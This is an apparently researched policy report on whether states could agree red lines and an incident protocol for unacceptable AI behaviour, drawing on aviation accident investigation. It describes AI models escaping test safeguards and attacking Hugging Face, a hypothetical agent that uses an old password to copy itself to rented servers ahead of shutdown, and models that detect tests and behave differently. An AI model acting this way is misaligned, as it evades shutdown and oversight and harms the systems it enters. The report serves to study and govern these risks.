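# Feasibility of a global standard and shared intervention protocol for unacceptable AI behaviour

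## What an international regime for unacceptable AI behaviour would consist of

An international regime for unacceptable AI behaviour would be a set of rules and procedures agreed by states. It would define what artificial intelligence (AI) systems must never do, and who reports, judges and stops such behaviour when it occurs. As of December 2026, no such regime exists. Governments took up the idea that year after AI systems had bypassed the safeguards around their own tests and entered computers they had no permission to use. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which models that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face in July. In September, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026),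 and the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

### Models, agents and the off switch

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) listed seven in May 2026, five of them American, one French and one Chinese, and stressed that the list keeps changing. Legislators need a more stable definition than "most capable", and most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set it at 10²⁶. Sexton considers compute a workable proxy that officials will have to keep adjusting. The category was meant to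 single out exceptional models, but the research group Epoch AI counted at least 30 above the European threshold by June 2025 and projected 357 by 2030.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which *Beyond the Binary* describes as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, and warns that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. If that gap holds, a dangerous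 ability that a few companies restrict today could be available in a free download within about a year.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It can make plans, create files, act on the web and hand tasks to other agents. Engineers build one by connecting a model to software that lets it operate a computer, and Sexton points out that the model is not always a frontier model. Rules that cover only frontier models therefore miss some agents. Agents are also the systems most likely to produce a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly, adding that there must be no clear path to regaining control.

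Who can switch a model off depends on where its weights are. A developer that runs a model on its own or rented servers can block one customer or withdraw the model from everybody. A business that uses an agent can stop that agent. A cloud provider, which rents out computers, can shut down the machines, often without knowing what was running on them. A state usually can't switch a model off itself. If its law allows, it can order a developer or cloud provider on its territory to act, but beyond its borders it has to ask another government. Each copy of an open-weight model has to be switched off separately. Developers that signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in November promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes copies that others have downloaded.

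### The six parts

A regime for such systems needs six working parts. In order, they are:

1. **The standard** sets the red lines, the limits that an AI system, its developer or its user must not cross under any circumstances, and defines what counts as an incident.
2. **Reporting** carries word of an incident, or of a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), from the people who noticed it to people who can act on it.
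3. **Escalation** passes the gravest of those reports from one company or country up to an international response.
4. **Intervention** stops or contains the system.
5. **Verification** checks, by means other than trust, that companies and states keep to what they agreed.
6. **Participation with enforcement** brings in the states and companies whose absence would defeat the purpose, and makes it costly to break the rules.

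Reporting, escalation and intervention make up an intervention protocol, an agreed procedure for who is told of an incident, who decides and what they do about it.

Most of the six already have prominent advocates. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what scientists and company heads asked for at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways to verify commitments and a notification system for incidents that matter to global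 security. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

Fewer people have offered an international design for intervention than for any of the other five parts. In Xinhua's account, nobody at the meeting proposed an international power to order a model stopped. The signatories of the Call published by the President of Finland did not ask for one either. They want states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. It is still open what the governments would do once convened.

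### How an early failure disables the rest

The order of the parts matters, as a hypothetical incident shows. A shipping company in country B uses an agent to keep its booking system available. The agent runs on a model hosted by a developer in country A. When staff schedule a shutdown for maintenance, the agent finds an old password, rents servers in country C and starts copies of itself there. One copy floods a port's computers in country D with requests, stopping the cranes for a day.

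All the copies depend on the developer's servers in country A, so the developer could end the episode in a minute by blocking one account. But the four countries have no shared definition of an AI incident, and no one tells the developer. The shipping company logs a software fault and restarts its system. The port reports to its own police that unknown people have carried out a cyberattack. The cloud provider in country C is being paid by the customer and has received no complaint.

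Even if the other five parts existed and worked well, the international body's experts, on call day and night, would have nothing to escalate, because the body could receive only a police file about a cyberattack. Nobody would ask the developer to block the account. Inspectors visiting the developer a year later would find its incident log in order, because its staff never knew of anything to enter. Nobody would be penalised, because nobody would have broken a rule. If the countries had instead agreed that an agent gaining access nobody gave it is a reportable incident, whatever the damage, the shipping company would have had to report it and name the model on the first day, and somebody could have called the developer.

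The new incident channel between the US and China has a gap like the one in this story. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet on the channel does not define an incident. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), does not define one either. It also calls the technology "artificial intelligence", although according to the White House the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The two governments may have agreed on a definition in private. That would help the officials who use the channel, but companies cannot use a definition they have not seen to classify their incidents.

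Moderate weaknesses in the standard, reporting, escalation and intervention also compound. If each works 90 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all four work together in about 66 percent of cases (0.9⁴). If each works 70 percent of the time, the figure falls to 24 percent. Real failures would cluster, so the true figure would differ, but the protocol cannot succeed more often than its weakest step.

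Verification and enforcement determine whether companies and states keep doing their part when it is burdensome, though they rarely decide the outcome of a single incident. A developer that reports its failures candidly has a strong reason to stop if its rivals stay silent.

### Three senses of "feasible"

People who argue about whether such a regime is feasible often mean different things by "feasible". Technical feasibility is whether anyone can detect the behaviour, or carry out the measure, at all. One severe difficulty is that frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw so much of this in one Anthropic model that it did not regard its own tests as reliable evidence of the model's alignment (how far it acts as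 people intend).

Institutional feasibility is about whether a body with a staff, a budget and legal powers can do the job in time. Acting in time is the hard part, because an incident can be over before governments meet. The July attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and diplomats do not usually convene that quickly when the cause of an event is still unknown.

Political feasibility depends on what states will accept, and the clearest statement on record comes from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan reports that Kratsios welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and said the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". This position rules out American consent to a strong central authority for now, but it leaves room for a direct channel between the two governments,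 which the United States had just agreed to open.

A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Recalling an open-weight model is technically impossible, whatever governments agree. A developer can easily shut down a model it hosts, but a rule that lets a foreign body order the shutdown would meet fierce political resistance. A telephone line for incidents poses no technical problem and has the consent of the US and Chinese governments, but it is unknown whether the officials on it would learn of an incident soon enough to use it.

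The three also affect one another. A government that cannot check whether a rival is complying has a good reason not to sign, so a technical gap in verification becomes a political obstacle. Conversely, if legislators require developers to keep full records of what their agents do, investigators can establish facts that they otherwise could not.

### What a signature binds

AI safety announcements tend not to distinguish between four forms of commitment, which differ in whom they bind and what happens after a breach.

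| Form | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that ratify it; companies only through the laws those states pass | A violation of international law, with whatever penalties the treaty provides |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it | Whatever that law or contract provides, such as losing the right to sell a product |
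| Political declaration | Its signatories, but not in law | Criticism and embarrassment |
| Voluntary commitment | The companies that make it, usually not in law | Lost reputation, and in some countries a claim for misleading the public |

None of the AI safety agreements that governments reached in autumn 2026 is a treaty. The White House Accord of September is a voluntary commitment by six companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Nine heads of state or government and nine companies endorsed the Paris Declaration, which the French safety group CeSIA complained lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

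Weak forms of agreement can be reached quickly. Seven weeks separate the September Call from the Paris Declaration, while treaties commonly take years. Weak agreements can also lead to binding rules. The Paris signatories committed themselves to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a non-binding standard could become binding on a developer as soon as the developer's regulator adopts it.

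In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein goes further and argues that the companies have to lead. Writing before the autumn agreements, Goldstein expected Washington to stay deadlocked for years and thought only the companies could contain the risks, since they are creating them. The argument is strongest for shared testing and reporting, which companies can begin without waiting for legislation. It is much weaker for enforcement, because a voluntary coalition has no power over a developer that declines to join or that leaves when it starts losing customers over its promises.

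### What earlier regimes can show

Proposals for an AI regime usually borrow from an existing institution. Goldstein recalls that Altman suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, in 2024, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has mentioned both the IAEA and CERN, the European physics laboratory, which has no inspection role. These institutions do quite different jobs, so it is more useful to look for a precedent for each part of the regime.

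Existing AI law is the closest material for the standard. Reporting can draw on aviation, where investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and on drug safety, where a harm may show up only across many separate reports. The main precedent for escalation is the response to epidemics. The treaties on early warning and assistance for nuclear accidents are relevant to both escalation and intervention. The precedent for verification is nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures the IAEA uses to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. All of these regimes offer lessons about participation and enforcement.

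A working precedent is good evidence on the institutional and political questions because it shows that states, including rivals, once accepted a duty of this kind and that some body managed to administer it. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information because a crash hurts them both. Goldstein makes a similar point about the United States and the Soviet Union, which contained the risk of nuclear war because both wanted to.

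Precedents do not prove that such a regime is feasible, partly because people tend to pick regimes that survived, and the proposals that states rejected left no institutions to compare. Precedents may also be of very little use on the technical question of verification. Nuclear accounting works because material taken from a store is then missing from it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts what is there will find nothing missing.

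## Defining unacceptable AI behaviour

A red line can limit what people do with AI, what an AI system itself does, or what the system is able to do. Most published lists mix these limits, which causes problems later because each kind needs different evidence. For example, a regulator can test a model's abilities before release but can punish misuse only after it happens.

### Use, behaviour and capability

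For biological weapons, a red line on use forbids a person from using a model to develop a pathogen. A red line on behaviour forbids the model from helping, whoever asks and however they word the request. A red line on capability forbids a developer from releasing, or even building, a model that could help.

| Kind of line | Evidence of a crossing | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Messages, purchases and other traces of what a person did | Investigators, and the company that hosts the model |
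| Behaviour | Logs of the system's answers and actions | The developer or the business that runs the system; for an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy |
| Capability | Test results, such as a comparison of novices working with and without the model | The developer, and any outside testers it lets in |

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors distinguish limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. For example, a limit on behaviour could forbid an agent from spying through webcams, even if spying would help with a legitimate request. They expect governments to enforce limits on use mainly by punishing people afterwards, and limits on behaviour partly through design requirements, as with other machines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo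 and colleagues, 2026) treats capability as a separate category and also includes bans on outcomes, which forbid a harmful result regardless of intent. Authorities enforce these bans through incident reports and liability.

These rules could have applied very differently to the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had lost control of the models, so there might have been no culprit under a rule on what people may do with AI. The models would have broken a rule on behaviour as soon as they entered computers without permission. A rule on capability could have applied even earlier, once tests showed that the models could mount such an attack.

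Banning a dangerous capability can stop harm early, but it also blocks legitimate uses. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to the engineers who repair those flaws. Rules on capability also depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

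Rules on behaviour pose a different problem. A developer may be unable to prove compliance even if it wants to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that developers should have to show in advance that a system will not cross a line, but concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot. Nobody can reliably trace why such a model gives a particular answer, and people keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards).

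### What the main lists prohibit

The earliest of the main lists is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Beijing statement. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Three of the statement's five red lines concern capability. No system should be "able to" copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about the other lines. The line on power-seeking concerns behaviour, and forbids systems to "take actions" that unduly increase their power. The line on weapons of mass destruction forbids systems to add substantially to what people can already do, so checking it requires comparing people with and without the system.

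The scientists would require developers to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will stay within the limits. The limit on deception is the hardest to test because a model that can deceive its evaluators will pass.

Two months later, sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies may base a threshold on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Two companies could therefore judge the same model differently if one considers its capabilities and the other considers its safeguards. The thresholds are strict red lines only when a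 company can't keep the risk below them, in which case it has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations at the same summit would develop shared thresholds.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these lists with the force of law. It bans practices including subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, the scraping of facial images and some forms of live facial recognition in public. Nearly all of these bans limit how AI is used. A further ban, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual or intimate imagery of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher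 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The new ban does more than limit use. It covers systems built to produce such images. According to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, it also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. A regulator could presumably establish this by prompting the model, without waiting for a victim to complain. The ban is therefore close to a limit on capability, with an exception for providers that take proper precautions.

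Article 5 does not ban cyberattacks, loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The EU addresses these risks through its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories promise to assess the risks and not to proceed while they are unacceptable.

China has a similar division between binding rules on content and voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for extra protection, and red lines, which can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework prescribes benchmarks to test for this. Both kinds of line are based on capability,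 and developers are free to ignore them. The government's own AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published, recognises weapons proliferation and loss of control as risks but is also voluntary.

China's binding rules require proof in advance, which the Beijing scientists wanted for catastrophic risks. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots that could sway opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Among other things, they must show that the model upholds "core socialist values". The rule shows that a large state can make a model's release depend on tests of its behaviour.

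The French safety group CeSIA and the think tank The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which was launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, a deadline now weeks away. The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

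They sort their examples into uses and behaviours. The uses include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that pass themselves off as human. But most of the behaviours they list are abilities, as with systems "capable of replicating" without authorisation and systems that people cannot immediately shut down. The difference would matter in a dispute. An accused developer could answer that its model has never copied itself, but that would be a defence only if the rule prohibited the behaviour rather than the capability.

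### Which domains the experts agree on

The organisers of the Global Call have held six workshops in five countries since its launch. They report that the same six domains came up independently each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

The agreement is real but not fully independent. One of the six workshops was the Seventh Athens Roundtable, which The Future Society organised in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports seven domains from that meeting. The participants treated manipulation and children's safety as one domain and added two others: autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

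The Global Call also covers infrastructure, but as a target of cyberattacks. The Athens participants were also worried about operators who voluntarily give an AI system control of a power grid or water system. Their human rights domain covers political surveillance, AI that decides criminal sentences, and decisions that people cannot challenge. This domain has no counterpart among the six, although the Global Call does give mass surveillance as an example of a red line, and all 193 UNESCO member states have adopted a recommendation against it.

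Agreeing on a domain of risk is also much weaker than agreeing on where to draw the line within it, so a list of seven headings from London would still have left almost everything to negotiate. On loss of control, the Athens participants discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time, denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial services, and banning hidden communication between models. The Future Society stresses that these ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

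### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

National laws might supply the missing wording. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined that possibility for nineteen countries and territories, plus the European Union. They call these "middle powers", meaning jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets or rule-makers. The sample includes France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Peru and the United Arab Emirates.

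The team searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026 for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. They sorted these into risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. They used a language model to propose much of the coding, checked each entry against the original text, and had outside experts review the results for each jurisdiction. They found 101 legal and policy documents with 382 relevant provisions, only 22 percent of which are in binding law.

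Of these provisions, 127 are prohibitions: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect, and almost none fall in the domains that most worry the experts.

| Domain | Global Call workshops | Athens Roundtable | Prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found |
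|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | One |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | None |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Few, nearly three quarters of them Emirati |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes, with military escalation | Not examined |
| Manipulation and children's safety | Yes, as two domains | Yes, as one | Many |
| Control of critical infrastructure | Only as a target of cyberattacks | Yes | None |
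| Human rights and justice | No | Yes | Fifteen |

The Athens domains cover 54 percent of the prohibitions, and the Global Call's six domains cover 43 percent. Most of the difference comes from Article 5, because eight of its bans on surveillance and biometrics fit none of the Global Call's six domains. The largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample therefore falls outside the list that campaigners present as the point of agreement.

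Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to existing law. Most countries already have laws on child abuse material and online harm and need only amend them to cover the AI version, but they had no earlier law about software that resists shutdown. The jurisdictions that do address loss of control share no threshold or trigger. Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales, in Australia, asks about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's Code says developers should not proceed.

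The prohibitions are also weak on detection. More than half of the 127 do not specify who would detect a breach. Absolute bans, the form closest to a red line, are the weakest, as 27 of the 39 specify no means of detection. Many of these bans are in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints.

The study's sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, and all military and national security rules. The jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, so the proportions do not represent the world as a whole. The study also covers what documents require, not what officials do. Countries with no frontier developer have little reason to write rules about training. The findings are good evidence that negotiators will find little national law to copy on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but much weaker evidence that states would refuse such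 rules if somebody drafted them.

### Self-replication as a test case

Self-replication looks like one of the easier behaviours to define. The OECD.AI essay suggests that it suits a technical definition better than power-seeking does, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. But the existing wordings would prohibit different things. Russell and his co-authors propose that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. The Beijing statement rules out any system that is "able to copy or improve itself" unless a human has explicitly approved and helped.

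Suppose an engineer tells an agent to back up a server that happens to hold the agent's own weights. If the agent does so, it copies itself on instruction, so it hasn't crossed the line that Russell and his co-authors drew. The Beijing wording is stricter because it covers what an agent is "able to" do. An agent that can run the backup command can probably also run it unasked, so it is able to copy itself without approval. Read literally, the statement prohibits any capable agent with access to its own weights, however well it behaves.

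A safety team might put a model in a sealed environment, leave its weights within reach and watch whether it copies them. If every copy is a violation, the team breaks the rule by running the test, and developers have a reason to stop testing for it. An exemption for tests solves this, but it must cover only copies that stay inside the test environment, and a copy that gets out should count as a full violation. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

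Unprompted self-copying is sometimes the clearest violation, as when the shipping company's booking agent copied itself to rented servers ahead of a shutdown. But many agents are designed to start further agents to divide up a large task. Nobody approves each new agent individually, though the user has approved the general arrangement, perhaps without knowing that it involves copies.

It is also unclear what "itself" means when an agent copies itself. An agent that runs on a hosted model usually has no access to the weights, but it can copy the surrounding software, including its instructions and memory, and the copy then calls the same model over the internet. If such an agent stops a port's cranes, the harm to the port is the same whether the agent copied the weights or only the software.

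A testable version has to settle all of these points. It might read:

> An AI system must not place or start a copy of itself on any computer unless a person responsible for the system has approved this in advance. A copy means the system's weights, another running instance of the system, or a new system of similar ability that it has made. A standing approval is valid if it names the computers and the maximum number of copies. Copies inside a sealed test environment are exempt while they stay there.

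Under this wording, the backup is allowed if the engineer knew what was on the server and named the destination. The copy in the safety test is allowed until it leaves the test environment. An agent may start ten helpers if its user has approved ten, but not an eleventh. The approval has to come from somebody responsible for the system, because if the consent of the computer's owner were enough, an agent could satisfy the rule by renting a server from a cloud provider that accepts customers automatically.

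To test for compliance, an examiner would give the system a task, the tools to copy itself and a reason to do so, but no approval. The examiner would then check the logs for any transfer of weights, new instance or new account. If the system makes no unapproved copy in 300 independent runs, the examiner can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate under those conditions is below 1 percent. But a system that handles a million similar tasks a day could stay below that rate and still copy itself thousands of times a day. If the system recognises the test and behaves differently during it, the bound does not apply to its behaviour in deployment.

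The draft also misses a good deal:

- **Persuasion.** An agent could talk a person into approving the copy, or into making it. The Athens participants raised the same worry about models that use people as proxies to get around restrictions.
- **Other systems.** One agent could copy a second agent, which copies the first, and neither has copied itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* argues for monitoring groups of agents as well as single ones. Replacing "itself" with "any AI system" would close this particular gap, at the cost of covering a great deal of ordinary software work.
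- **Self-improvement.** The Beijing statement covers it and the draft mostly doesn't. A system that rewrites its own weights in place has made no copy.
- **Theft.** A person who steals a model's weights and runs them has crossed a line on use, and the model has done nothing.
- **Missing logs.** Somebody who runs an open-weight model at home may keep no record of what it did.

### Too vague or soon obsolete

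An obvious objection to any such list is that its terms will be either too vague to enforce or so detailed that they soon go out of date. Power-seeking is the standard example of a vague term. The OECD.AI essay suggests defining it as an action that substantially increases a system's capability to achieve goals in future, but that would cover an agent that installs a useful program. Russell and his co-authors admit a similar difficulty with advice about weapons, because whether it counts as effective help depends on what the user already knows and intends.

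Precise rules become outdated, and countries set different thresholds. South Korea's threshold for training compute is ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model whose training compute falls between the two thresholds is in the EU's class of models with systemic risk but not in Korea's equivalent. More efficient training also lets developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so models that either threshold was meant to cover will gradually fall below it. The Athens participants thought any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary, because developers already use AI to build better AI and the process has no natural point at which to stop it.

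The objection is strong against a long list that tries to cover every serious harm, but weaker against a short one. Russell et al. propose three tests for a good red line: the behaviour is clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable, and unacceptable everywhere. Breaking into computers comes close to passing all three, as does unapproved self-replication if its terms are briefly defined. Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which the presidents of the United States and China both rejected in 2024, also comes close. Discrimination fails the third test because countries protect different groups. Power-seeking is not clear enough to pass the first, so a sensible drafter would instead ban some of its more concrete forms, such as opening financial accounts without permission.

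For weapons, several Athens participants wanted to rely on the existing biological, chemical and nuclear treaties instead of negotiating new and possibly weaker ones. States have already agreed on what those treaties forbid, but they lack a measure of how much help from a model is too much. Specialists can work on that measure. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of possible misuses of AI in March 2026.

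Even a short list needs someone to revise it, and Article 5 shows that a legal list can change fairly quickly. In February 2026 The Future Society noted that the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom had recently opened investigations into sexualised deepfakes of children. By December the EU's new ban was in force. But the EU's legislature can outvote dissenters. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, members passed the wider package of amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. An international body that needed every state's consent could take far longer.

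States could reduce that problem by writing the prohibitions into the agreement and letting a technical body amend the definitions and tests. "No unapproved self-replication" could stay unchanged for decades, while the body decided each year what counts as a copy, which approvals are valid and how many test runs are enough. The body would learn most from incidents and near misses, because these reveal cases the drafters failed to imagine. The Future Society argues for developing red lines and incident reporting together for the same reason. States would still have to decide how much authority to delegate, since the body could widen the ban by redefining "copy".

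## Aviation: reporting and investigating without blame

Civil aviation has had international rules for learning from accidents since 1951. They are based on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO writes the rules, but it does not normally investigate crashes and cannot ground an aircraft. National authorities do both, so aviation is a good test of how much states can achieve with common procedures but no central authority.

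### What states must do after an accident

According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Article 26 of the convention requires a state to open an inquiry when another member's aircraft has an accident on its territory involving death, serious injury or a serious technical defect. The detailed rules are in Annex 13. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the annex's standards bind every member that has not notified ICAO that its own rules differ, while its recommended practices are only advisory.

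ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), the tenth edition of the annex, defines an accident as an event in which somebody dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains major structural damage, or the aircraft goes missing. A serious incident is one with a high probability of an accident, and the difference between the two "lies only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft, even if nobody was hurt. The four countries in the example of the shipping company's booking agent had no such definitions.

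The state where the event occurred must quickly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the state where its operator is based. For jets and heavier aircraft, it must also notify ICAO. It must not wait for missing details before sending the notice. One country often has several of these roles. When an Indonesian airline's Boeing crashes in Indonesia, Indonesia is the state of occurrence, registry and operator, and the United States is the state of design and manufacture.

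The state where the accident happened leads the investigation unless it delegates the task. Each of the other states may send a representative, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives and advisers may examine the wreckage, help read the flight recorders, see all relevant evidence and join the deliberations about causes. They may not disclose findings without the leading state's consent. A state whose citizens died has narrower rights: its expert may visit the scene and receive the facts cleared for release and the final report. The manufacturer's engineers therefore help investigate their own product under the direction of a foreign official.

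*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives the deadlines in the annex's current edition (July 2024). After an accident that attracts heightened public attention, investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. The other states involved have 30 days to comment on the draft final report, or 60 if they ask for more time, and the investigators should append any comments they reject. The final report should be public within twelve months if possible. Otherwise, the state leading the investigation must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

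Under the current edition, if the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, one of the other states may ask in writing to take over, and should go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days.

States do break these rules. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reported in November that national agencies were publishing too few accident reports. In March, ICAO acknowledged that some investigations had ended early or been handed over entirely to other organisations, so the final report was late or never appeared. The concern arose from recent accidents in which investigators suspected unlawful interference. ICAO's remedy applies from November 2028 and includes guidance that a state with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation or invite foreign observers, but the state can still decline to do either.

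### Why investigators do not assign blame

The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents. States must keep it separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. Investigators may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or medical information for other purposes, unless the judicial authorities decide that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. ICAO explains that people who see their statements used in disciplinary or criminal cases may stop talking to investigators.

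This separation does not give anyone immunity, because prosecutors can build a case from other evidence. After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing settled in January 2021 for more than $2.5 billion.

The current edition also requires the investigating body to be independent of the aviation regulator, which may have contributed to the accident by approving a bad design. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems in use, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

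### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no means of warning pilots at other airlines.

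The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised lenient treatment to people who used it. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the programme caused misgivings because the agency collecting the reports could also punish the people who wrote them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

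Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in a flight can file a report. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* regulation, the agency may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but waives the fine or suspension under four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

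- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

Two ASRS analysts screen each report within five working days. They may call the reporter to clarify details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, remove all identifying information and destroy the original. ASRS cannot order changes, but if a report reveals a hazard, the analysts alert whoever can correct it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

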